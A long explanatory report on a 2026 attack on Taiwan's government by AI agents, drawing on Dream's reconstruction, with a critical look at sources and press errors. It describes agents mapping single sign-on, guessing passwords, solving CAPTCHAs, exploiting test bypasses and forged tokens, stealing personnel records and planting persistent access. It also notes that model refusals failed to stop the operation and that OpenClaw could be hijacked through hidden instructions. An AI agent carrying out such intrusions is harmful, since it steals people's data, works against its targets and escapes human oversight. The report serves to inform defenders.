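# Dream's August 2026 account of the AI-run attack on Taiwan's government

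## Dream, AI agents and the order of events

Between 1 and 4 July 2026, a team of AI agents broke into an Asian government's computer systems and copied personnel records. AI agents are programs in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps. An unidentified person or group, here called the operator, set up and directed the agents. The Israeli cybersecurity firm Dream reconstructed the intrusion from files the operation left behind and published its account on 12 August without naming the government. The Financial Times named Taiwan the same day, and on 13 August Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July.

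Most of what the public knows about how the agents worked comes from Dream, so it matters who Dream is and what it sells. Blanchard and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, that Dream declined to share its data with them. Tenable, another security company, noted in *The Agentic AI threat cluster* that only Dream had published a technical analysis of the recovered files.

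### The company behind the account

Shalev Hulio, Sebastian Kurz and Gil Dolev founded Dream, which some reports call Dream Security, in 2023. Hulio, the chief executive, previously co-founded and ran NSO Group, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported when Dream raised money early that year. NSO makes Pegasus, spyware for breaking into mobile phones. Kurz, a former chancellor of Austria, is Dream's president, and Dolev is its chief technology officer. Such founders are very useful to a firm whose customers are states. Few cybersecurity start-ups can match their contacts, according to The Next Web's *Dream raises $260m at $3bn, tripling its value in 16 months*.

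Dream says it works with governments and operators of critical infrastructure in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and employs about 350 people in Tel Aviv, Abu Dhabi and Vienna (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*). It sells three products. Sphere defends governments and infrastructure against attacks by foreign states, and Atlas brings together a government's scattered data for analysis. Hero is built on AI agents, and Dream's *Sovereign AI and National Cyber-Defense Platform for Nation States* advertises it as a tool that finds and patches vulnerabilities autonomously. The company markets all three as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state runs within its own borders and under its own control, without depending on foreign cloud companies.

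Investors valued Dream at roughly $190 million in November 2023, at almost six times that in February 2025, and at $3 billion in June 2026, when it raised another $260 million. Globes' *Dream Security raises $260m at $3b valuation* described the product as protection against state attackers such as Russia, Iran and China. In the same newspaper's Hebrew edition, Gilad (2026), in *הגיוס שמקפיץ את חברת הסייבר של שלו חוליו*, cited an estimate that Dream's annualized revenue had recently passed $100 million. SecurityWeek reported that Dream planned to use the new money to expand its platform across several regions, including Asia.

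Dream has a commercial interest in these findings. About two months after that funding round, it announced that AI agents had broken into an Asian government, and it sells defences against such attacks to governments, including some in Asia. Amir Becker, who explained the findings to the press, is the company's chief business and strategy officer. "Governments simply aren't ready for the threat that autonomous AI is introducing," Becker said, as quoted by Lagonsin. That may well be true, but it is also a sales argument. Becker does have the background to judge an intrusion, as Paganini (2026) points out in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, having spent years running cyber operations for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In the autumn, chief executive Hulio also urged governments to seek sovereign AI and rely less on American systems, as Collins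 (2026) reported in *‘You want to control your own AI’*.

Dream had published research on hacking campaigns before its account of the July attack. On its blog, it describes an espionage operation of December 2025 and January 2026 in which hackers sent diplomats, election officials and policy officials malicious documents disguised as diplomatic briefings. It also describes a January 2026 attack in Southeast Asia, in which hackers delivered malware through the update system of the antivirus program eScan. Dream also uses the blog to promote its products, and one post among the research compares its offering with Claude Code Security, a competing product from the AI company Anthropic.

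None of this makes the account of the July attack false, and security firms routinely publish research partly to win customers. Dream's commercial interest gives readers the most reason to question its judgements of degree, such as how little the humans had to do or how far behind governments are. It gives them much less reason to question whether hackers used AI agents against Taiwan at all, because the ministry has said that they did. The counts of accounts and records fall in between, because they are specific enough to check, but an outsider would need the files to do so.

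### Agents, frameworks and single sign-on

Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, distinguishes AI agents from chatbots by their ability to execute commands, run software and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, a chatbot can explain how to book a train seat, whereas an agent can open the railway's website, compare departures, fill in the form and buy the ticket. If the first train is full, the agent can try the next one without asking.

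The model inside an agent still only produces text. The agent framework, the software that gives the model tools, memory and tasks, turns that text into action. It sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, typically a browser and a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model responds with a next step, and the framework performs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or ends the attempt. The framework also saves notes, because a model on its own retains nothing between sessions. For example, a framework with access to someone's email and calendar could find a message from the dentist, enter the appointment, and save a note that the person prefers mornings.

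Saved notes also help investigators. Dream worked from a 160-megabyte archive of 1,395 files that the operation generated as it ran.

A framework can also run several agents at once, giving each of these sub-agents its own target or task. For a family holiday, one sub-agent could compare flights while another looked at hotels and a third checked visa rules, and the framework would then combine the results. In the July operation, up to eight sub-agents worked in parallel. Dream counted 12 attack waves, or rounds of such coordinated activity, over the four days.

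The last term, single sign-on, is an arrangement in which one login opens many connected systems. For example, a student might sign in once to a university account and then read email, borrow library books and see exam results. Users have fewer passwords to remember, and the organisation can manage access in one place. To make the shared login work, each connected service needs the address where its users sign in, and some of that information is visible from outside. According to Tenable, the July agents started from a single government portal and found 21 connected systems behind it.

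### Hermes and OpenClaw

Dream found that the tool was based on two existing agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, so the operator did not have to write one from scratch. Nous Research, an American AI company, develops Hermes (in full, Hermes Agent). The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw. Both are free to download and open source, which means that anyone may read the code, change it and run it on their own machine without asking the makers or telling them why. According to Tenable, the operator combined the two and added a component to choose between possible lines of attack.

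Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security, part of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, described the ordinary uses of the AI agent OpenClaw in *小心AI代理變資安破口 資安署提醒導入OpenClaw應落實五項資安防護* (2026), a press release of 25 March. It wrote that people were already widely using such tools to automate everyday tasks. Add-ons called skills let OpenClaw book tickets or make videos. People in Taiwan had nicknamed the program "the lobster".

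The agency's press release warned of a danger to people who install OpenClaw, which is different from what happened in July. The program has extensive rights over its owner's computer and runs around the clock, so an outsider may be able to turn it against its owner by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads or malware in a skill that it installs. In July the attacker used their own agents, so they didn't need to hijack anyone else's. They broke in using the same features that make a good assistant (access to a browser and a command line, and the ability to keep running overnight).

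The evidence that the attackers used OpenClaw is stronger than the evidence for Hermes, because both Dream and the ministry named OpenClaw. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (Liu, 2026), a CNN report, quotes the ministry's statement that the hackers "combined conventional operations with AI agents such as OpenClaw". Dream is the source for Hermes, which is at least plausible because investigators have found other hackers using it. Antoniuk reports that records on a server belonging to Silent Lynx, a group with suspected links to Kazakhstan, showed Hermes helping with reconnaissance and data collection against Central Asian governments. The group ran Hermes mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither framework ties its user to one model, so knowing that an attacker used Hermes or OpenClaw does not establish which model did the reasoning.

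### From the intrusion to the ministry's statement

Four dates in the summer of 2026 matter for what follows.

- 1–4 July: the intrusion. Tenable gives the exact days. The Financial Times story, as excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Linked Hackers Hit Taiwan in Unprecedented Autonomous AI Cyber Attack*, puts it at "four days at the start of July".
- 20 July: Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security begins to send out warning alerts while it investigates.
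- 12 August: the Financial Times publishes its story, having been the first outlet to receive a briefing from Dream. Dream's own post, *Inside a Multi-Agent AI Framework Used to Compromise Government Entities in Asia*, appears the same day.
- 13 August: the Ministry of Digital Affairs issues its statement.

Some reports mistakenly give 20 July as the day the attack began. One is HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack*, which reprints the opening of a Guardian article and refers to an attack on government agencies "which began on 20 July". The error probably comes from the ministry's statement, which mentions the attack and the date close together. As Blanchard and Satter report it, the ministry's monitoring units detected the attack in July, and the institute issued its alerts from 20 July on. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan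 government websites* (2026), from the Central News Agency, also gives that date for the alerts.

The error matters because it makes Taiwan's response look faster than it was. If the attack had begun on 20 July, Taiwan would have been warning its agencies on the first day. In fact, the alerts started 16 days after the last attack wave, and by Dream's account the agents had already taken the personnel records. It is less clear how long the authorities had known, since the ministry dated its detection only to "July". They may have spotted the intrusion while it was running and taken two weeks to understand it, or they may have learned of it shortly before the 20th.

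It is also unclear who noticed the attack first. According to Liu and the Financial Times excerpt, Dream did, but the ministry credits its own monitoring units. Lagonsin reports Dream's statement that it notified the affected bodies through the national channels for computer emergencies, but gives no date for the notice. If the notice reached Taipei before 20 July, it could have prompted the alerts. If it came later, Taiwan found the attack independently, and Dream's files added detail to a case that the authorities had already opened.

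## The intrusion of 1–4 July 2026, stage by stage

The files that Dream recovered cover 12 attack waves in four days. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the fullest retelling of Dream's post, divides the attack into six stages. The agents mapped the government's systems, read documents meant for developers, got in, moved from one system to another, took data, and looked for further targets. Neither SecureWorld nor Tenable matches the stages to particular waves, and some stages probably overlapped, since several sub-agents worked at once. Most of the order is still clear, because the agents had to crack passwords before they could try them on other systems.

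Every figure for the scale of the attack comes from Dream. The ministry said it had fully investigated the scope of the impact, but Blanchard and Satter's report of its statement gives no number of accounts or records.

Reports differ on how many agents took part. According to *Farming The Mainframe* (2026), an article in the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT that cites Dream's post, the sub-agents were labelled A to Q, which makes 17 labels. No more than eight ran at the same time. The summary of a Taiwanese news article, 三立新聞網's *「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭*, gives the number as 81, which doesn't match Dream's account. Twelve waves of up to eight sub-agents could add up to 81 launches, but neither SecureWorld nor Tenable reports such a total, and it would count tasks handed out.

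TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* has a different error. A subheading says "eight AI models" assembled the hacking tool, but the eight were agents, and a single model can run many agents at once. The agents were also parts of the tool, which the operator had put together.

### One portal, 21 systems

The agents began with one public government portal. A web page sends code to the visitor's browser, and that code often contains the addresses of other services the page relies on. According to SecureWorld, the agents read the portal's code and the public information about its login. From these they worked out how the national single sign-on was organised and which systems used it.

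The agents mapped 21 connected systems but did not necessarily break into all of them. Neither SecureWorld nor Tenable says how many the agents later entered.

The weakness at this stage was that the systems revealed a lot about themselves to anyone who looked. Some of that is unavoidable with a centralised login. Tenable writes that any organisation with one exposes the same category of information, and advises organisations to check whether they publish more than they need to. The advice seems sensible, although Tenable sells software for finding such exposure and so has a reason to stress the danger.

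### The developer documents

A link in the portal's code led to a public website with instructions for connecting to the national single sign-on. Organisations publish guides like this so that programmers can add the shared login to new services. Tenable reports that Dream described following the link as a fully autonomous decision, meaning that no person told the agents to do it. The agents copied the guide and downloaded two sample projects, which contain ready-made code showing how to make the connection.

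They then ran an automated review of the sample code to look for mistakes. Programmers often copy samples into their own work, so a mistake in a sample can turn up again in the services based on it. The review yielded no confirmed way in. It did find a weakness called cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page causes a logged-in user's browser to send a request the user never intended, but Tenable notes that this weakness played no part in the breaches.

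The agents got in through faults on the government's own servers instead. According to Tenable, these faults could have been found by ordinary black-box testing, in which a tester probes a system from the outside without seeing its code. Studying the code behind the national login led to no confirmed break-in, although it is the part of the attack that sounds most like expert work. The guide may still have helped the agents understand how the systems fitted together.

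### Weak passwords and faulty login checks

The agents found several separate ways in. Lagonsin and SecureWorld describe four kinds of weakness:

- Employees had passwords that an outsider could guess.
- Developers had left testing functions in place on live systems, and some of these treated any visitor as a logged-in user.
- One service accepted forged login tokens.
- A database of users was open to anyone, with no login at all.

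The agents got into 85 accounts, the best-known figure from the attack, by trying likely passwords at a portal for government employees. The portal used CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated programs out, but the agents solved them. Tenable adds that no human operator had to test the accounts one by one.

The agents found working passwords for 85 employee accounts. SecureWorld and Tenable don't report how many accounts the agents tried, so we can't tell whether weak passwords were common or limited to a small minority of employees. An attacker needs only a few working passwords when each account also gives access to other systems.

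The page description of *疑中國駭客發動 首例！AI自主網攻台灣*, from the Taiwanese outlet 台灣大紀元, wrongly applies the figure to websites, referring to a break-in at "at least 85 Taiwanese government websites" (in translation). This makes the attack sound far wider than it was, since 85 websites would be four times the number of systems the agents even mapped.

The other three weaknesses did not depend on anyone's password. Programmers building a website often add a shortcut that skips the login so they can test pages quickly, and they are supposed to remove it before the site opens to the public. Some of these shortcuts were still in place, and the agents found them although no public document mentioned them.

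A login token is a digital pass that a website issues after someone logs in. The browser sends the token with each new request, and the website should check that it is genuine. One of the government's services did not check properly, so the agents could use a forged token. The open user database had no protection for the agents to defeat.

These three weaknesses affect how much blame the employees deserve. Even if every employee had chosen a strong password, the agents would still have had several ways in that only the people who built and maintained the systems could have closed.

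### Moving between systems

The agents then tried the cracked accounts on the internal systems that trusted the shared login. According to SecureWorld, 84 of the 85 accounts worked there without any further check. The 98.8% figure is 84 divided by 85.

The percentage mostly reflects how single sign-on works rather than the agents' skill. The agents had the employees' real passwords, so the connected systems let them in as they would have let in the employees. The weakness was the lack of a second check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. Many organisations require one before giving access to anything sensitive, and it would probably have stopped an intruder who had only a password. SecureWorld doesn't explain why the remaining account failed.

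The 98.8% figure covers only accounts that the agents had already cracked, so it leaves out every password guess that failed. It also does not measure the share of the government's systems that they entered. Logging in to a system did not necessarily give the agents control of it, because an employee's account normally opens only what that employee is allowed to see. A clerk's account might open a staff directory and a leave calendar, while a system administrator's could open nearly everything.

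The ministry also described this part of the attack, though in less detail. SecureWorld reports the ministry's statement that the agents used backup and test systems as pivot points to reach other systems. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that the ministry referred more loosely to "secondary systems". Organisations often maintain such machines less carefully than their main ones, because few people use them and a fault doesn't disrupt anyone's work. The statement is consistent with Dream's finding that developers had left testing functions accessible to outsiders. Dream and the ministry may be describing different machines, but the ministry, which had its own investigation, also pointed to neglected parts of the network.

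### The data taken, and a way back in

The agents took at least 2,564 personnel records, which most outlets round to "more than 2,500". Blanchard and Satter write that the records came from Taiwan's justice ministry. Dream declined to name the government to them, so they probably relied on the Financial Times's identification of the targets.

The number of records is about 30 times the number of cracked accounts. According to SecureWorld, the agents combined the cracked accounts with services that required no login and hidden access they had gained to the systems, so they did not have to collect the records one account at a time. The number of employees affected may be smaller than the number of records, since one employee can have several entries in a personnel system. SecureWorld and Tenable don't describe what the entries contained. A list of names and job titles would do the employees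 much less harm than one with home addresses and identity numbers.

SecureWorld lists other stolen data as well:

- a full copy of a user database
- details of the government's internal network
- login details for internal databases
- the secrets that connected systems use to identify themselves to the single sign-on service.

Headlines hardly mention these items, probably because no counts accompany them, but they may have been more useful to the operator than the personnel records. Personnel records show who works where and could perhaps help someone write convincing fake emails to those people later, while working login details can open a system directly until someone replaces them. A government cleaning up after an intrusion therefore needs to find out which secrets the intruder copied and change all of them, including those that only machines use.

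Lagonsin reports that the agents also established persistent access on a government web application, which means they could return without repeating the original break-in. This is a common step in espionage, and it can let an intruder back in even after employees have changed their passwords.

It is not known whether the operator used this access after the last attack wave on 4 July. The operator had time to do so, since Taiwan's warning alerts began only on 20 July. The affected agencies had finished dealing with the attack by 13 August, according to the ministry's statement in Blanchard and Satter. That should include removing the intruders' access, although the statement as reported doesn't mention it.

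### Further targets: scanned, not breached

In the last stage, the agents targeted systems beyond those they had already entered: a nuclear safety agency, a government email system, at least seven energy companies, and companies that supply the government with information technology. Suppliers attract attackers because they often have access to their customers' systems, so a break-in at one supplier can give attackers a way into several government offices.

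Many reports give the impression that the agents broke into these organisations too. Lagonsin writes that the attack "moved into" the nuclear safety agency and the energy companies, and that it "reached" the suppliers and the email system. Tenable uses "reach" for all of them. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* says the attack "extended to" the agency, the suppliers and the energy companies, and Focus Taiwan says the attackers expanded their operations to the agency and the energy companies. The headline in 三立新聞網 goes furthest, stating that the nuclear safety agency was hacked.

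Dream's own wording is more modest. In a sentence that CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes in full, Dream says the attacker "expanded the operation" to the four kinds of target, "scanning them all in parallel for misconfigurations, exposed admin interfaces, and exploitable vulnerabilities". The misunderstanding probably started here, because a writer who kept only the first half of the sentence would leave out "scanning".

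Scanning a system means sending it requests to see what responds and whether the responses reveal a known weakness. Other accounts support the narrower reading. Blanchard and Satter write that the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities. SecureWorld describes all four kinds of target as scanned, and Exploring ChatGPT calls the activity "reconnaissance". All of these accounts are based on Dream's, so they cannot independently confirm what happened. They do show that Dream did not claim a breach at the suppliers, the email system, the nuclear safety agency or the energy companies.

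The difference is largest for the nuclear safety agency, because a reader who learns that hackers broke into it may imagine them near the controls of a reactor. The agency is a regulator, so even a successful break-in would not have put them there. The scans still created a risk, because a list of weak points at an energy company is useful to anyone planning a later attack, and the operator could have kept such a list after the agents stopped.

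Reports also differ slightly on the number of energy companies. Dream wrote "7+", which Tenable reports as seven and Exploring ChatGPT as more than seven. The safest reading is "at least seven".

### Old weaknesses

Lagonsin reports that the agents did not rely on zero-days, which are undisclosed software flaws that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Zero-days are valuable because no update exists to stop them, but finding one can take an expert a long time, and an attacker who can get in with a guessed password does not need one.

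Tenable adds that no single entry in the CVE list drove the attack. The list, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that numbers known software flaws. Security teams often check it for products they use and install the updates. That routine would have missed most of what the agents exploited, because the weaknesses were in how the government had set up and maintained its own systems. A software maker's update can't fix an employee's weak password or remove another organisation's forgotten testing function.

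Tenable is not entirely consistent on this point. Elsewhere in the same article, it lists publicly known vulnerabilities among the techniques used in the attack, but it doesn't name one that the agents exploited in Taiwan. The agents searched public vulnerability databases for ideas as they worked, so they may have tried some catalogued flaws, but the weaknesses that Dream reportedly confirmed are all more mundane.

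SecureWorld calls these weaknesses "not novel" and points out that security teams have for years urged organisations to fix them. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, concluded in the same article that if the agents used known kinds of weakness, defenders can look for them too and repair many before an attacker arrives. Kelley is right that the repairs are possible, but because the agents needed only a few weaknesses, a government with 21 connected systems has to find the faults in all of them.

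The faults also did more damage together than any would have done alone. A guessed password at an employee portal might have exposed only one person's details. But the internal systems accepted the same login without a second check, so the password opened those too, and the agents could collect still more from services that required no login. According to SecureWorld, a handful of moderate faults became a serious breach because an AI system could find and combine them within days.

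Trey Ford, the chief strategy and trust officer at Bugcrowd, told SecureWorld that agents could map so many systems and crack so many accounts in four days because they never stop working or run out of ideas. He also said that an agent cannot know which of the 21 systems matters to its owner. Bugcrowd connects organisations with human security researchers, so it has a business interest in agents having that limit.

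## How the tool chose and changed its strategies

The operator's tool had 21 connected systems to explore and ran at most eight sub-agents at a time, so it had to choose where to send them first. Dream considered how it made these choices the most striking part of the attack. The company said the tool kept ranking possible routes into the government's systems and reordered them as evidence came in, according to a Financial Times passage quoted by Paganini.

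Tenable reports that the human operator added "Bayesian decision engines" to Hermes and OpenClaw to coordinate the sub-agents. The agents chose their own next steps, but they weighed the options using a method the operator had given them.

### Dividing the work

Each sub-agent in a wave had its own target or technique. One could examine a login page while another looked for databases open to the public. If one reached a dead end, up to seven others carried on. The sub-agents then reported back, and Exploring ChatGPT writes that their findings informed later waves.

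In comments that TechRadar published, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says the change was in how the agents combined their findings, since conventional scanners have worked at machine speed for twenty years. A scanner typically lists weak points and leaves a person to work out what to do about them. The July agents took working passwords from one system and used them to get into others.

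Attackers had also split work among AI agents before. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes hackers who used the company's model Claude to break an attack into small technical tasks and hand them to sub-agents.

### Two levels of scoring

A Bayesian method starts with an estimate of how likely something is and revises it with each new piece of evidence. People do this informally when they look for lost keys. They might first think the keys are in yesterday's coat, search it and find nothing, and then consider the car more likely than before.

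SecureWorld describes two levels of scoring. The first rated confidence in each finding. A suspected weakness could start with a low rating and get a higher one if a scanning program also detected it or a direct check confirmed it. The second rated whole routes, which usually took several steps. A route scored well if the agents had already confirmed much of it and seemed unlikely to meet an obstacle they couldn't get past.

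The tool needed both levels because a route that begins with a solid finding can still fail at a later step.

SecurityBuzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days* reports that the tool dropped low-confidence leads and scored each route before committing agents to it. According to Lagonsin, the tool then shifted effort toward the most promising routes.

An experienced hacker makes similar judgements, usually without putting a number on them. The numbers let the tool compare many routes quickly, but they were only as reliable as the estimates behind them. SecureWorld doesn't explain whether the AI model supplied those estimates or the operator fixed some in advance, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the model and how much from the person who designed the scoring.

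### Learning Cycles

When a route failed, the tool sent another agent to search the internet for a new approach. These sessions appear in the tool's logs as "Learning Cycles." The agents looked through vulnerability databases, the code-sharing site GitHub and published security research for methods that suited the software the government used. The tool used the results in the next attack wave.

In a Learning Cycle, an agent looked something up and the framework carried the result forward. The name is a little misleading because, in the technical sense, a model learns when its developer changes it through training. Neither SecureWorld nor Lagonsin describes any such training.

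Tenable calls the behaviour "genuine adaptive behavior rather than simple scripted branching". A scripted program works through a list its author prepared, whereas these agents searched for methods nobody had given them. Dream's description supports that judgement, but Tenable appears to have relied on Dream's published analysis, so its verdict is a second interpretation of the same evidence.

It is harder to tell how much the research helped. SecureWorld does not trace any of the confirmed break-ins to a Learning Cycle, and the weaknesses behind them were all of familiar kinds. A headline on the technology site Tom's Hardware is therefore generous in describing a tool that "continuously devised effective hack strategies in real-time". The research may have helped match a known method to a particular system, or the model's training may already have covered enough.

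### How the agents checked their findings

An AI model can report a weakness that does not exist, and any plan that relies on that weakness will then fail. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the Claude operation, which became public in November 2025, "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful".

The July tool had a procedure for catching such errors. According to SecureWorld, it counted a finding as confirmed only after six separate rounds of verification. Lagonsin reports that separate agents did the rechecking, not the agent that made the finding.

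The tool discarded seven findings as false alarms. In one case, the agents suspected an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database, but later worked out that an email server had taken too long to respond. Human testers make this mistake too, because either such a flaw or a slow server can delay a response.

The seven discarded findings show that the checks caught some errors, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many findings the agents made in total and how many false ones passed all six rounds. Seven false alarms among 20 findings would suggest that the agents were error-prone, while seven among 2,000 could mean either that the agents were very accurate or that the checks missed most of their mistakes.

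The six rounds were less independent if one AI model ran all the checking agents, because the agents could share its blind spots and make the same misjudgement six times. Testing a finding on the real system gives much better evidence than another agent's opinion. The agents could test the 85 cracked accounts this way, by trying each password to see if it opened the account.

### The 99% forecast

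The tool's most successful route led from the cracked accounts into the government's internal systems. SecureWorld reports that the tool calculated a 99% probability of success before taking this route, and considers the forecast confirmed because 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%, got through. This match is weak evidence that the tool could accurately predict its success.

Statisticians call this ability calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 99% likely happen about 99% of the time. If a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, for example, it should rain on about 90 of them. Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts, because the weather on one day is very little evidence.

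If the 85 accounts had been independent tests, each with a 99% chance of success, we would expect about one failure (1% of 85 is 0.85), and there was one. With a 90% chance each, we would expect eight or nine, and one or none would occur in only about one of every 740 sets of 85 tests. The July result would then be strong evidence for the 99% forecast over a 90% one.

The accounts all used the same single sign-on, and the internal systems accepted its logins without a second check. Once one account got through, nearly all the others would too, so we learn little more about the system's defences from trying 85 accounts than from trying the first.

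The result is therefore much closer to one test than to 85. The tool gave the route a 99% chance of working, and it worked. In a single test, success is only 1.1 times as likely under that forecast as under a more cautious 90% one, so the result gives little reason to prefer either.

The two percentages also measure different things. As SecureWorld describes it, the 99% was the chance that the route would succeed, while the 98.8% is the share of accounts that got through. A handful of accounts might have been enough to reach the data, so the two figures are probably close partly by coincidence.

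A proper test would also need the tool's other forecasts. SecureWorld gives the figure for the most successful route, and picking a success after the event tends to make any forecaster look good. Routes that scored highly and then failed would be more informative. A route's score also rose as the agents confirmed its steps, so the tool may have reached 99% when little about the route was still in doubt.

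The route was still sensible. An experienced human intruder would probably have chosen it too, because trying a working password on connected systems is a standard step.

### The model, the people and the failed routes

Hogue-Spears notes that Dream's report does not identify the AI model that ran the agents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names OpenClaw and Hermes Agent in its entry on the attack but lists the model only as "Large language models".

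CyberScoop and TechRadar refer to open-source AI models, while Lagonsin, who reports Dream's own description, writes of "public AI models and open-source agent software". "Public" could mean that anyone can download the models, or that anyone can pay to use them over the internet. The difference matters to investigators because a company that runs a model for its customers may have records of their requests and can close their accounts. If the operator ran a downloaded model on their own machine, no such company was involved.

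DeepSeek's models are an obvious guess for the attack on Taiwan, since Silent Lynx ran Hermes mainly on them. Tenable also describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who paired Hermes with a DeepSeek model to scan for vulnerabilities, a case disclosed on 30 July by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. But Tenable knows of no connection between that hacker and the attack on Taiwan. The operator may have used several models, since SecureWorld refers to them in the plural. The models' built-in refusals did not stop the operation.

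It is also unclear how often people stepped in. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, said in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* that people selected the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework. They could have done all of that before the first wave began.

The reports are vaguer about human involvement during the four days. Lagonsin writes that the agents worked "without human direction at each step", which would be true even if the operator had intervened every few hours. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* goes further and says the system decided what to do next without human intervention. But the ministry called the attack a "hybrid approach", which may mean people did some of the hacking by hand, or only that the agents used familiar methods.

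The twelve waves came over four days, an average of three a day, so the operator would have had regular chances to read the results and change the plan. SecureWorld writes that no human directed the next move after a Learning Cycle. A timestamped list of the operator's instructions would show whether that was true throughout, but neither SecureWorld nor Lagonsin gives one.

They also don't give the number of routes that failed. Two failures are fairly clear. The agents reviewed sample code but found no confirmed way in. They also tried to use a web shell, a program that lets an intruder control a server remotely, but according to Hogue-Spears, Dream's step-by-step account records that a login requirement blocked it, although Dream's summary says that the attackers installed backdoors.

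Without the total number of attempts, an outsider can't tell how much effort the ranking saved. If the tool found its best route on the third attempt, the scoring worked very well, but if it took 300 attempts, the agents succeeded more through persistence than judgement. A program that can run eight agents day and night can easily keep trying.

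## The August disclosures: Dream's evidence, Taiwan's confirmation and the suspected China link

Dream's archive probably contains much of what its published account leaves out, including the failed routes and the operator's instructions. According to Blanchard and Satter, Dream said it had recovered the agents' "complete operational workspace". Investigators usually infer an intruder's plans from traces left on the victim's systems. Dream had the attacker's files, so it could follow the agents' choices as well as their results.

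### How Dream came by the files

SecureWorld reports that Dream uncovered the workspace while investigating the campaign, so Dream seems to have known about the attack before it had the files. SecureWorld doesn't explain how Dream learned of the attack or where the files were.

A discovery that Unit 42 announced two weeks earlier shows one way this could have happened. Tenable reports that the Chinese-speaking hacker in that case set up Hermes incorrectly and accidentally exposed a whole workspace. The workspace held tool settings, login details, attack scripts, target lists and logs of the agents' sessions. The operator of the July attack used the same framework and may have made a similar mistake. But Dream could also have received the files from a hosting company or a government, or taken them from the operator's server.

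How Dream obtained the files affects how far we can trust them. If Dream copied them from a server the operator was still using, they are probably much as the agents left them. If someone else passed them on, that person could have removed or added material first. The claim that the files are complete is also hard to prove, because an investigator can check that they are consistent with each other but may not be able to tell what the operator deleted.

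### What the logs can and cannot show

A log from an AI agent usually contains both the commands and responses it exchanged with another computer and the agent's own commentary, such as a note that a login succeeded. The commentary is less reliable because a model can misread a response. For example, it might mistake an error page for a successful login, then repeat the mistake in every later summary.

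An investigator should therefore count successes from the responses and treat the agents' summaries as leads to check. The tool's own rechecks can't replace that count, because other agents carried them out. The press reports don't specify whether Dream based its figure of 85 accounts on the responses or the summaries.

There is better evidence for the theft of data. According to Tenable, Dream analyzed the language of both the operator's communications and the stolen government data in the archive. So the archive held at least some of the stolen data, and Dream could examine it directly instead of relying on an agent's report that it had copied the records. A model can also invent plausible records, but the agency that owns the real ones could quickly rule this out by comparing a sample with its staff lists.

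The evidence for a lasting way back into the systems is weaker. Hogue-Spears noticed that Dream's summary and its step-by-step account disagree about the backdoors. The explanation may be simple, such as a second backdoor that worked, but an outsider would need the underlying logs to check.

Even a perfect set of the agents' logs would not show what the operator did with the personnel records after copying them to another machine, or who, if anyone, paid for the operation. The logs may also leave out hacking that people did by hand, because the agent framework would not normally record a break-in carried out with an ordinary program on a different computer. An account based on the logs will therefore tend to overstate the agents' share of the work, even if the logs are accurate.

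The strongest check would be to compare Dream's archive, which holds the attacker's side of the evidence, with the server records that Taiwan's government should have. Each login attempt should appear in both, at the same time and for the same account. None of the August reports mentions such a comparison.

### How Taiwan's name came out

The Financial Times relied on one person familiar with the matter to identify Taiwan as the target, according to the Central News Agency's *金融時報：疑與中國有關駭客利用自主AI工具 入侵台灣政府網站*, a Chinese-language summary of the story. Dream would not confirm the name, citing company policy, but said it had told an "Asia-Pacific" country about the intrusion.

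A careful reader could still have guessed that the country was Taiwan. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which government websites normally use only in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The scan of a nuclear safety agency also fits Taiwan best, because neither Hong Kong nor Macau has a nuclear power station.

Dream didn't give Reuters its data or the government's name, so Blanchard and Satter attributed the identification to the Financial Times and the technical findings to Dream. The Financial Times received a briefing, but the Central News Agency's summary doesn't mention whether the newspaper's reporters saw any of the files.

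The ministry first refused to discuss the attack. Its spokesperson told the Financial Times that the matter was confidential and that the government handles all incidents involving its agencies or critical infrastructure under established procedures. The spokesperson did say that AI agents in general create problems for defenders, both by automating attacks and by being a new weak point themselves.

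This position lasted less than a day. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk carried the Central News Agency's summary at 5:57 on the morning of 13 August. At 11:34 it published *境外駭客發動AI Agent攻擊政府機關 數發部啟動應變聯防* (謝, 2026), a report on the ministry's press release. After that, the public no longer had to rely on an anonymous source for the claim that hackers had used AI agents against Taiwan's government.

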